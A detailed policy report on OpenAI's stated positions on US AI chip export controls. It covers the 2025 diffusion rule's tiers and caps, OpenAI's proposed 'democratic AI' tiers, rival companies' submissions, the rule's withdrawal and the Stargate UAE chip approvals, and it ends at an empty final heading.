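# OpenAI's positions on US chip export controls, from the AI diffusion rule to the Gulf deals and the China chip bills

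## The AI diffusion rule and OpenAI's first response, January 2025

The US government uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips. These rules forbid the sale of a listed technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since January 2025, two administrations have rewritten the controls on AI chips more than once. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has an interest in the outcome because it trains and runs its AI models on large numbers of these chips, sells AI services abroad and plans data centres in other countries.

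Chris Lehane, then vice president for global affairs, was OpenAI's main voice on these questions in January 2025. By October, when he signed a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025), he was chief global affairs officer. His Global Affairs team publishes policy papers on OpenAI's blog and files submissions with government, including OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the same White House office for the administration's AI Action Plan. The team also writes a weekly Substack newsletter, *The Prompt*, which had reached 58 issues by June 2026, according to its directory page on Reletter. A signed filing is better evidence of the company's position than an executive's remark to a reporter, and either is better than a second-hand account of its lobbying.

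### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifies its controls on hardware by the number of chips needed to train an advanced AI model. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers it consists of, until its outputs become useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers often publish their basic designs, so rivals can learn those easily, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

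In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to sell advanced chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. It expected the Chinese military and intelligence services to use the chips for weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. In 2023 it adjusted the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country on its most restricted list.

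The 2023 changes responded to diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips through foreign cloud services, or using shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import them. The changes therefore extended the licence requirement to chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati technology company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The Biden administration liked the result but thought such negotiations were too slow to repeat country by country.

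The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that as of January 2025 Chinese developers had made only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. The count is consistent with chip export controls working, but it cannot separate their effect from that of other American advantages. The institute, which favours strong controls, acknowledges that smugglers have moved substantial quantities of chips into China.

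The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the 2022 and 2023 restrictions remained in effect after the diffusion rule ended. Since January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has used case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200.

### How the diffusion rule worked

BIS issued the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. It was an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

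The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country. It sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon named Tier I, Tier II and Tier III.

Tier I of the Biden rule covered the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy as many chips as they wanted without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies based elsewhere, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

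Tier III was the barred group. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in this tier, along with Macau and some poorer or war-torn states. For this group the rule changed almost nothing, since BIS already refused most license applications.

Tier II, the new part of the Biden rule, covered all other countries, including Poland, the Baltic states, Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would presume in favour of approving licence applications for a Tier II country until the chips licensed to it reached a country cap, and would refuse applications after that. The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 as a whole. A government could have its country's cap doubled if it gave Washington suitable security assurances.

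Nobody buys chips in those units, so the cap needs converting. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains the score as a chip's processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, leaving out the gain from a shortcut known as sparsity. Take the Nvidia H100, a data centre chip from 2022 that, as the Institute for Progress notes, still powers some of America's largest AI data centres. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

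- score of one H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- chips under the cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Poland could therefore import 49,901 H100s over three years on ordinary licences, at a cost of roughly $1.25 billion, according to Barath Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That is about twice as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and the H100s are better chips. The cap applied to total computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Harithas calculates that it allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or about 13,200 of the later GB300s.

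The cap had two exceptions. A buyer outside the barred group could order up to 26,900,000 units a year without a licence if it bought directly rather than through a distributor. The second exception covered "validated end users", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) term for data centre operators that had passed a security review. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips for these operators did not count against the host country's cap.

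An operator based in Tier I could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in Tier I and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator based in Tier II got a separate allowance for each country, which rose every quarter. BIS set these allowances to trail the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need by about 12 months.

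| Limit in the Biden rule | Units of processing performance | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Vetted Tier II operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Vetted Tier II operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
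| Vetted Tier II operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The last row matches the 320,000-chip figure in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It also shows that BIS wanted companies to accept American security terms and cut their supply chain ties to China. One company that did both could install more than six times as many chips as its whole country could import without such a company.

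The rule also introduced a control on model weights, which affected OpenAI directly by restricting where it could keep its models. BIS required a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would presumptively deny licences for destinations outside Tier I. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model had reached that threshold. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished models weaker than the best published one, so the threshold would rise over time. Companies based in Tier I could still store controlled weights in their own facilities in a Tier II country if they met security conditions. Ordinary use of a model through an app or a programming interface needed no licence, so a customer in Warsaw could go on using ChatGPT.

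### What OpenAI published on the same day

Also on 13 January, OpenAI released *AI in America*, its 15-page Economic Blueprint, a policy programme with a foreword by Lehane. Its export passage covers frontier models, which OpenAI defines as the large language models that lead on capability benchmarks. OpenAI asks for rules that would let AI companies "securely share frontier models with US allies and partner nations", so that those countries build on American technology rather than technology funded by the Chinese Communist Party. It also asks the government to "limit the export of frontier models to adversary nations", which might misuse them or take the intellectual property.

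This is similar in aim to the rule's control on model weights. But "allies and partner nations" is vague, and the rule had just split those countries into a less restricted group and a more restricted one. It is impossible to tell from the Blueprint whether OpenAI would have put Poland or the Emirates in the less restricted group.

The Blueprint discusses chips as something for America to make and pay for, and contains nothing about chip export controls, country caps or the diffusion rule. OpenAI lists chips with data, energy and talent as "the keys to winning on AI" and wants enough chips and energy to make computing power cheap and abundant. It also proposes a "Compact for AI", under which the United States and its partners would ease access to capital and supply chains and agree on common security standards. A government could run a chip export policy through such a compact, but OpenAI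 does not suggest that.

OpenAI's (2025) blog post launching the Blueprint does not mention exports. In a 20 February notice on the same post, OpenAI announced one revision to the Blueprint, which added proposals on workforce development. Lehane spoke to the press on launch day. In Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, he compared AI to electricity and asked whether $175 billion of uncommitted investment would come to the United States or support "PRC-led infrastructure". Axios summarised the export proposal as a wish to "free up" the export of frontier models to allies, which is a little stronger than OpenAI's wording and omits the half about adversaries.

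Searches found no direct statement by OpenAI on the diffusion rule from January 2025. TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* mentions the Blueprint but includes no comment from the company on the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 67 formal comments in docket BIS-2025-0001, and searches found none from OpenAI. The company may have spoken to officials in private, which these searches would not show.

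Others in the industry were more outspoken about the rule than OpenAI. In its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), published on the morning of the rule's release, the Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "deeply disappointed". Nvidia and Oracle had already lobbied hard against the rule. By contrast, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which OpenAI's rival Anthropic filed on 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule and asks the government to strengthen it.

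### The argument over the rule

Olivier Blanchard, research director at the analyst firm The Futurum Group, told TechTarget that the rule would slow the acquisition of advanced chips by countries of concern. The Carnegie Endowment sets out a fuller case for the rule, based on US bargaining power. Middle-tier countries wanted American chips and had no other large supplier. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for its own use. While that remained true, the United States could ask for security measures in exchange for access, and a general rule would get them faster than another G42-style negotiation.

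Harithas accepts much of this. He puts Huawei one to two generations behind and does not expect it to replace Nvidia in the short term. But in the CSIS paper he argues that Tier II countries would later come to understand that their AI plans depended on American goodwill and that the rule was designed to keep them a generation behind. He expects them to respond with a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift away from U.S. control" rather than open rebellion, perhaps towards a modest set of chips and models that a group of them could run for themselves. The exemption for published weights might speed this up. A developer in Malaysia who trained a frontier model on American chips could avoid the control on model weights by publishing them, and China is the most prolific contributor to open models.

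The two sides also disagree about how many countries the caps would have affected in practice. The Carnegie Endowment argues that they mattered mainly to the few countries with the ambition and means to build major AI data centres. Harithas replies that those few include Malaysia, on course to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026, as well as India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. He adds that telling a country it was never going to win is different from forbidding it to try. In a comment to BIS, the Cato Institute separately objects that American developers need their models to be used worldwide for the data this yields. That objection seems weaker against this rule, which did not restrict use through apps and programming interfaces.

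BIS withdrew its support for the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so events never settled whether Harithas's forecast of drift or the administration's forecast of leverage was right. The exception for allies was still in the federal code in August 2026, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows.

OpenAI's January papers warn that $175 billion would go to China-backed projects if America did not attract it. This assumes, as Harithas does, that the rest of the world has alternatives to the United States. But OpenAI used the warning to argue for moving quickly, not to oppose the caps. The company did not address the tiers themselves until March 2025, when it proposed redrawing them around what it calls democratic AI.

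## OpenAI's March 2025 plan for new country tiers

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for the new administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on 13 March with 15 pages of proposals, which Lehane (2025) signed. About three of those pages deal with export controls, and they contain OpenAI's first known written position on the diffusion rule's tiers. The company wanted to keep three tiers but change what puts a country into each one. In its blog post announcing the proposals that day, OpenAI (2025) mentioned "updates to the AI diffusion rule" but not the tiers.

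In an interview that week, Lehane wanted tiered export rules that would protect American intellectual property and still get it into enough foreign markets, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He also said he had been at the White House the week before and had met administration officials many times about AI policy. Axios does not report whether they discussed chips.

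### "Winning diffusion"

OpenAI's stated aim is "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible holds democratic values and builds on "democratic infrastructure". Keeping AI technology away from China is only part of this aim.

The company borrows the business terms "total addressable market", meaning everyone who might buy a product, and "serviceable addressable market", meaning the part of that market a seller can realistically reach. It defines the total market for American AI as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies" and the serviceable market as the countries that "prefer to build AI on democratic rails". OpenAI wants Washington to help as many of these countries as possible commit to doing so. Their commitments would include a promise to deploy AI in line with democratic principles "set out by the US government".

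OpenAI approached export controls as a seller would. The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered how much computing power a middle-tier country could safely hold. By OpenAI's reasoning, once a country that wants to buy more reaches its cap, further sales are lost, possibly to China.

OpenAI calls its method "commercial diplomacy", which means using access to American AI to win markets and commitments from other countries. The idea predates the diffusion rule. In an October 2024 interview for *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election* (Albergotti, 2024), Lehane described the world as a set of circles around the United States. Its closest intelligence partners came first, then NATO and friendly countries in Asia. Further out were "swing states" in parts of Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere, which would have to choose between America and China.

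In the same interview, Lehane compared the moment to 1944, when governments met at Bretton Woods and built the postwar financial system on the US dollar. He said they expected the dollar to advance "small d" democratic values around the world, and that AI could do something similar. He admitted that the analogy was "a little bit strained at the technological level". He used it again in June 2025 in his foreword to OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, where he credited the United States and Europe with building "the financial rails for the world" and spreading democratic values in the process.

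The comparison with the dollar helps explain why OpenAI cares so much about the number of countries that join. A currency becomes more useful as more people accept it, and so does a computing platform as more developers build on it. The comparison is much weaker as an argument that American AI will make countries more democratic, because dictatorships also held dollars and didn't have to govern differently to do so.

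### What OpenAI means by democratic AI

OpenAI defines democratic AI as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". It then lists three principles, which it says come from its January Blueprint:

- a free market, with free and fair competition that drives innovation
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, as long as they follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and answer for it when they do not
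- stopping governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens" or to intimidate other countries

OpenAI writes that the principles "include" these three, so there may be others. Elections, independent courts and a free press are not among the three. Lehane gave a different list when he spoke to Brunswick Review for *A Race for the World* in early 2025, naming individual choice, privacy, the rule of law and wide access to the technology. He also wanted export policy to keep frontier models out of countries that do not share America's commitment to personal freedom, economic opportunity and the rule of law. That test concerns how a country is run and is stricter than anything in the March tiers.

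The Intercept's *OpenAI’s Pitch to Trump* (2025) says OpenAI leaves "democratic values" and "democratic infrastructure" largely undefined "beyond their American-ness". This is a little unfair given the three principles, though they describe a kind of AI and a kind of market without specifying what a foreign government must do to qualify. OpenAI also leaves it to the US government to write the principles that countries would sign, and the government could rewrite them after any election. A former employee told The Intercept that the company's national security language amounted to "sucking up to the administration". The source is anonymous, and The Intercept was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so this is weak evidence about motive.

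The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI’s Manifesto* (2025), published the day after the submission, makes a more substantial criticism. It calls the plan "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it uses trade to increase state power, and points out that OpenAI's first principle is a free market while its proposals would shut out Chinese competitors. OpenAI could answer that competition against a subsidised rival is unfair. It describes DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had attracted wide attention that January, as state-subsidised and state-controlled. The Internet Governance Project flatly denies this, and neither side gives figures.

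### The proposed tiers

OpenAI describes Tier I in two different ways. In its summary, countries "could be considered" for Tier I if they commit to democratic AI principles by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". On the next page, Tier I consists of American allies and other countries that have committed to the principles and pose a relatively low risk of diversion. Under the second description, allies seem to qualify without making any commitment.

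Buyers in Tier I would face no limit on quantity, since OpenAI asks the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". In exchange, their data centres would have to meet security terms. OpenAI suggests that these could include:

- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries
- no military or intelligence work for those countries or for "human rights violators"
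- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and no Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in Tier I
- cybersecurity, staff security and protection of model weights, all kept up to date and ideally coordinated among Tier I governments

OpenAI is less enthusiastic about export controls on model weights themselves. It writes that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models.

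In OpenAI's submission, the term on Chinese models is a condition on data centres, but several readers took it to be a general ban. The Internet Governance Project, for example, describes it as a call to ban Chinese models in all Tier I countries. TipRanks' *OpenAI urges U.S. to rethink AI export policies* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied that the company was seeking outright restrictions on the use of models like DeepSeek's. This account is second-hand but fits the submission's wording. OpenAI went further on hardware, asking Washington to "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", including Huawei chips.

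Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. OpenAI wants "stronger controls" on exports to them, but apparently no cap, because it proposes its Tier II measures "in addition to" the steps for Tier I. The restrictions would apply to individual buyers, so an operator in a Tier II country could buy advanced chips if it met the Tier I security terms and added further corporate governance controls and technical protection against diversion. OpenAI's example of such protection is "hardware-enabled mechanisms", security features built into the equipment, such as a way for a chip to report its location.

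A Tier II country would move up by adopting the democratic AI principles and getting better at preventing diversion. OpenAI wants the United States to set up a "transparent process" for judging when a country is ready, and to help its government strengthen security in the meantime.

Tier III countries would remain excluded. OpenAI again describes the tier in two ways, first as China and "a small cohort" of countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and later as China and any other country under a US arms embargo. These descriptions may cover different countries, since the US can embargo a country for reasons unrelated to China.

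For Tier III, OpenAI also suggests extending the controls to advanced chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, and to components used to make AI chips and data centres. Inference means running a trained model. Reinforcement learning also involves a great deal of inference, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the attempts that score well. OpenAI names no chip, but Nvidia's H20, which was sold to China, was an obvious candidate. It was worse than the H100 for initial training but excelled at generating text, and Anthropic (2025) had explained in its own submission a week earlier that the existing controls did not cover it. In March 2025 OpenAI was therefore open to tighter limits on what China could buy, although it wrote only that the strategy "could" include them.

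| | Biden rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in Tier I | The United States and 18 named allies | American allies, plus low-risk countries that commit to democratic AI principles |
| Chips for Tier I | No cap | No cap |
| Who is in Tier II | Every country not in another tier | Only countries with a history of diversion |
| Chips for Tier II | A country cap, with exceptions for small orders and vetted operators | No cap, but stricter terms for each buyer |
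| How a Tier II country gains | Security assurances double its cap | Adopting the principles and preventing diversion lead to Tier I |
| Who is in Tier III | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | China, countries aligned with it and countries under a US arms embargo |
| Chips for Tier III | Almost none | Almost none, with controls possibly covering more chips |

China is the only country that OpenAI assigns to a tier by name. It is in Tier III, as it was under the Biden rule. The other placements here are inferences from OpenAI's criteria. Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were all in Tier II of the Biden rule. Poland would join OpenAI's Tier I as a NATO ally. Switzerland is neutral, so it would probably have to commit to the principles to enter Tier I. The United Arab Emirates could land in Tier I or Tier II, depending on whether officials treated past worries about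 diversion through the Gulf as a "history of failing" to prevent it.

### Who would qualify, and who would decide

The entry test for Tier I includes no requirement about how a country chooses its rulers. A government that holds no elections could put AI tutors in its schools, give its citizens access to ChatGPT and argue, with some justification, that they had more freedom than before. If it also used AI for mass surveillance, the third principle ought to count against it, but OpenAI does not explain how to weigh the surveillance against the added freedom. Lehane sounded firmer that May. In an op-ed quoted by The Intercept, he discussed OpenAI's Emirati partnership and wrote, "Authoritarian regimes would be excluded."

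Looking at how a country would use American chips has some merit, because the chips give Washington some say over what happens in the data centres that use them but very little over the country's constitution. A promise not to run a surveillance system on those chips at least concerns the product being sold.

OpenAI names no agency to check that promise, and it proposes no way to measure "more freedoms" or a date from which to count them. Its "transparent process" is for countries moving from Tier II to Tier I, and it describes no equivalent for countries that start in Tier I. It also describes no process for moving a country to a lower tier. If a government made the commitment, filled its data centres and then used them against its own citizens, it would already have the chips. The Biden rule's list of 18 allies was crude, but any exporter could look up which countries were on it.

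Some countries would also fit none of the tiers. If Switzerland declined to sign principles written in Washington, for example, it would not have made the commitment that Tier I requires of a country that is not an ally. It has no obvious record of diversion, and Tier II is "limited to only those countries" that have one. It plainly does not belong in Tier III. The Biden rule's Tier II was a catch-all for such countries, and OpenAI removed it without replacing it. Officials could let them into Tier I anyway, which would make the commitment pointless, or put them in Tier II, which would treat them like countries with a record of diversion. The gap is large because most of the countries in Biden's Tier II would have faced some version of this problem.

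A buyer in a Tier II country must meet the Tier I security requirements, including control by a company headquartered in a Tier I country. Read literally, this would disqualify any locally owned company in a Tier II country. OpenAI's other suggested safeguard, hardware-enabled mechanisms, was still immature, since elsewhere in the same section the company asks for partnerships to develop and commercialise it. OpenAI may not have meant these terms to be applied so strictly, because it presents them all as things the policy "could" include.

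### The case for letting more countries in

The best defence of the plan is that it would leave Chinese suppliers with fewer customers. A cap on American chips leaves part of a country's demand for computing power unmet, and Huawei can try to meet it. Under OpenAI's plan, a country could buy all the American chips it wanted, but its data centres could not use Huawei's. OpenAI expects China to spread its AI through the Belt and Road initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, by "coercing countries" that need AI tools and money to build infrastructure.

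Two weeks earlier, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) had made the commercial side of this argument in more detail. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that customers in Biden's Tier II already worried about whether they would be able to get enough American computing capacity. He predicted that they would turn to China, and cited its rapid rise in 5G telecoms a decade earlier as a precedent. Smith had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million data centre expansion, and he wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why the rule had put their country in the second tier. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) also reports his claim that Beijing was already using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

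Given what China could sell at the time, OpenAI's argument is better as a forecast for the end of the decade than as a description of the market in March 2025. In its April comment on the rule, Anthropic said that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had half the computing performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200. It also cited an estimate that only 20 per cent of the older 910B chips were made without defects, with no improvement between 2020 and 2025. DeepSeek reportedly thought that Chinese hardware and software were years from being a viable alternative. This evidence supports the Carnegie Endowment's view that Washington still had leverage in 2025.

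The aim of keeping buyers away from Huawei also supports only the plan's wide entry, not its democratic conditions. Countries that fail the democratic test might buy from Huawei instead, so serving that aim means failing almost none of them. But a serious test will turn some buyers away. OpenAI wants both wide entry and democratic conditions, and it does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

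### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft asked for

Microsoft's position was closest to OpenAI's. Smith wanted to drop the quantity caps and stop placing "American friends" such as Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Poland and Switzerland in a second tier. He would have kept the rule's requirement that advanced chips go to secure, certified data centres, and its restrictions on what adversaries could do with AI services. He did not ask countries to commit to democratic principles. That makes Microsoft's version easier to administer, because a country's freedoms are harder to certify than a data centre. Microsoft had also changed its tone since January, when, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*, it was "confident" about complying with the rule.

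Google was more critical of the rule than OpenAI and less specific about a replacement. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed the same day as OpenAI's submission, supported the rule's national security goals but warned of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google wanted "balanced" controls and faster licensing but proposed no tiers. It promised a fuller analysis by the 15 May comment deadline.

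Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the US government to restrict the H20 and to lower the number of chips a Tier II buyer could get without a licence, which was then 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million worth. Under its proposal, countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

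*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) sums this up as even tighter limits on Tier II. That summary became incomplete the following month, when Anthropic also proposed letting Tier II countries with robust data centre security obtain more chips through agreements of this kind, according to *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, its summary of its April comment. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both proposed a way for middle-tier countries to get more chips. Anthropic's conditions covered smuggling, export law and military ties, which officials can write into an agreement and check. OpenAI asked for those and a commitment to freedom.

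Anthropic and Google wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would run the controls, and Microsoft wanted more for the bureau's parent agency, the Commerce Department. Just Security reviewed submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups and found that most called for strengthening the bureau. OpenAI's export section contains no such request, although its plan would have given officials the new job of judging how governments around the world use AI.

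## The end of the rule and OpenAI's data centre deal in the Emirates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, a week before companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had long opposed the rule and said President Trump had confirmed he would rescind it. The Commerce Department promised a simpler replacement that day but gave no date, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

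Altman did not mention export controls in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). They came up near the end of the hearing, when Cruz asked each witness what should replace the rule. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), published by Tech Policy Press, Altman replies that he "was glad to see that rescinded". He accepted that some constraints would be needed, but he wanted the government to think in terms of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would do its training and core research in the United States and build its largest data centres there. It also wanted to build "inference centers with our partners around the world", where finished models would run, and was already working with the government on that.

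Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to keep three tiers but change which countries were in each. Altman's answer to Cruz mentioned neither tiers nor democratic commitments for buyers. Microsoft's Brad Smith, testifying beside him, repeated his call to replace the caps with security standards for data centres, including controls to stop the Chinese military from using them in any country. Enforcing Altman's distinction between training at home and inference abroad would require some control of this kind, because chips that run models can also train them.

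Altman also told Senator Andy Kim that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips to the applications. Kim asked whether a country that built on American infrastructure would then use American applications. Altman said it "probably does make it marginally more likely", a modest claim given how strongly OpenAI's March proposals emphasised getting countries to build on American "rails". He also cited security, since a model trained on untrusted equipment might contain back doors or corrupted data.

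### What replaced the rule

On 13 May the administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in early 2026 that BIS had still not formally repealed the rule. An investor newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that BIS did so in November 2026.

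The older controls stayed in force, including the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf. A large sale to the Emirates therefore still needed Washington's approval, and the administration could ask for something in return. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on the day of Altman's testimony, called this approach "bilateral horse-trading" and advised against relying on it. Carnegie expected it to require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, too many for the government's staff to handle, and to produce either lopsided deals or a backlog that unintentionally stopped exports.

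Carnegie preferred to repair the tiers. It would have put Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union in the favoured group, given India a higher cap and told countries in the middle group that they could move up. OpenAI had also asked for a way for countries to move up, but through a "transparent process", whereas Carnegie thought leaving the exact requirements unstated would preserve American bargaining power.

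The administration came close to a general rule in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that in late February the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. The requirements would have depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted. Even close allies would have had to invest in American data centres before buying large quantities, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). In this respect the draft was stricter than the Biden rule, which had let 18 allies buy freely.

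The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. An administration official described it as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official quoted in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. A week before the withdrawal, the department had acknowledged internal discussions about formalising the approach it took in its Saudi and Emirati deals.

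On 16 March another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad. An analysis from Fudan University treats the programme as separate from the withdrawn draft, not a substitute for it. Promoting exports does not remove a licence requirement, so a Gulf buyer would still need BIS approval for its chips.

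BIS did issue a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for several country groups and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS cites the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries. The rule resembles OpenAI's proposed Tier II, which also covered countries with a diversion problem and treated buyers partly according to where their parent company was based, but it has no equivalent of OpenAI's democratic principles.

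### OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE

OpenAI began making its own deals without waiting for a replacement rule. In his written testimony, Altman presented OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres and support local AI start-ups. In exchange, the countries would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion programme of American data centres that OpenAI had announced in January with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase.

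On 15 May Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. A week later OpenAI announced that it would be part of the campus's first gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco as partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American sites and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI suggested that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

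Press reports that May described a preliminary ceiling of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. G42's share is the easiest part to compare with the Biden rule, which had set limits for vetted operators based in Tier II. If the chips were Nvidia B200s:

- score of one B200, from Harithas's conversion of the country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 35,900
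- G42's share for one year: 100,000 × 35,900 ≈ 3.6 billion units
- Biden limit for a vetted Tier II operator in one country: 1.6 billion units at the end of 2025, and 5.1 billion in 2027

One year's share would have been more than double the 2025 limit, and two years' share would have passed the limit for 2027.

The Commerce Department approved far fewer chips at first. In November 2025 it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. The GB300 is more powerful than the B200. Harithas's figure of 13,200 GB300s under the country cap implies about 59,800 units per chip, or about 2.1 billion units for 35,000 chips. If vetted, G42 could have installed that many under the Biden rule before the end of 2026, when its limit would have been 4.3 billion units. The first approval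 was therefore not a large change from the old policy in volume, although the reported ceiling was.

OpenAI relies on Oracle for much of the export work. Peter Hoeschele, OpenAI's infrastructure chief, told an Oracle conference in October 2025 that Oracle had "kind of become our one-stop-shop for any country", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). He said Oracle understood both OpenAI's internal security standards and the policy requirements for its projects. By then OpenAI had explored data centres in Argentina and Norway as well as the Emirates. The arrangement makes commercial sense because Oracle has long run data centres abroad. Because of it, a list of OpenAI's own licences, if one existed, might cover little of the company's work overseas.

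### The project in late 2026

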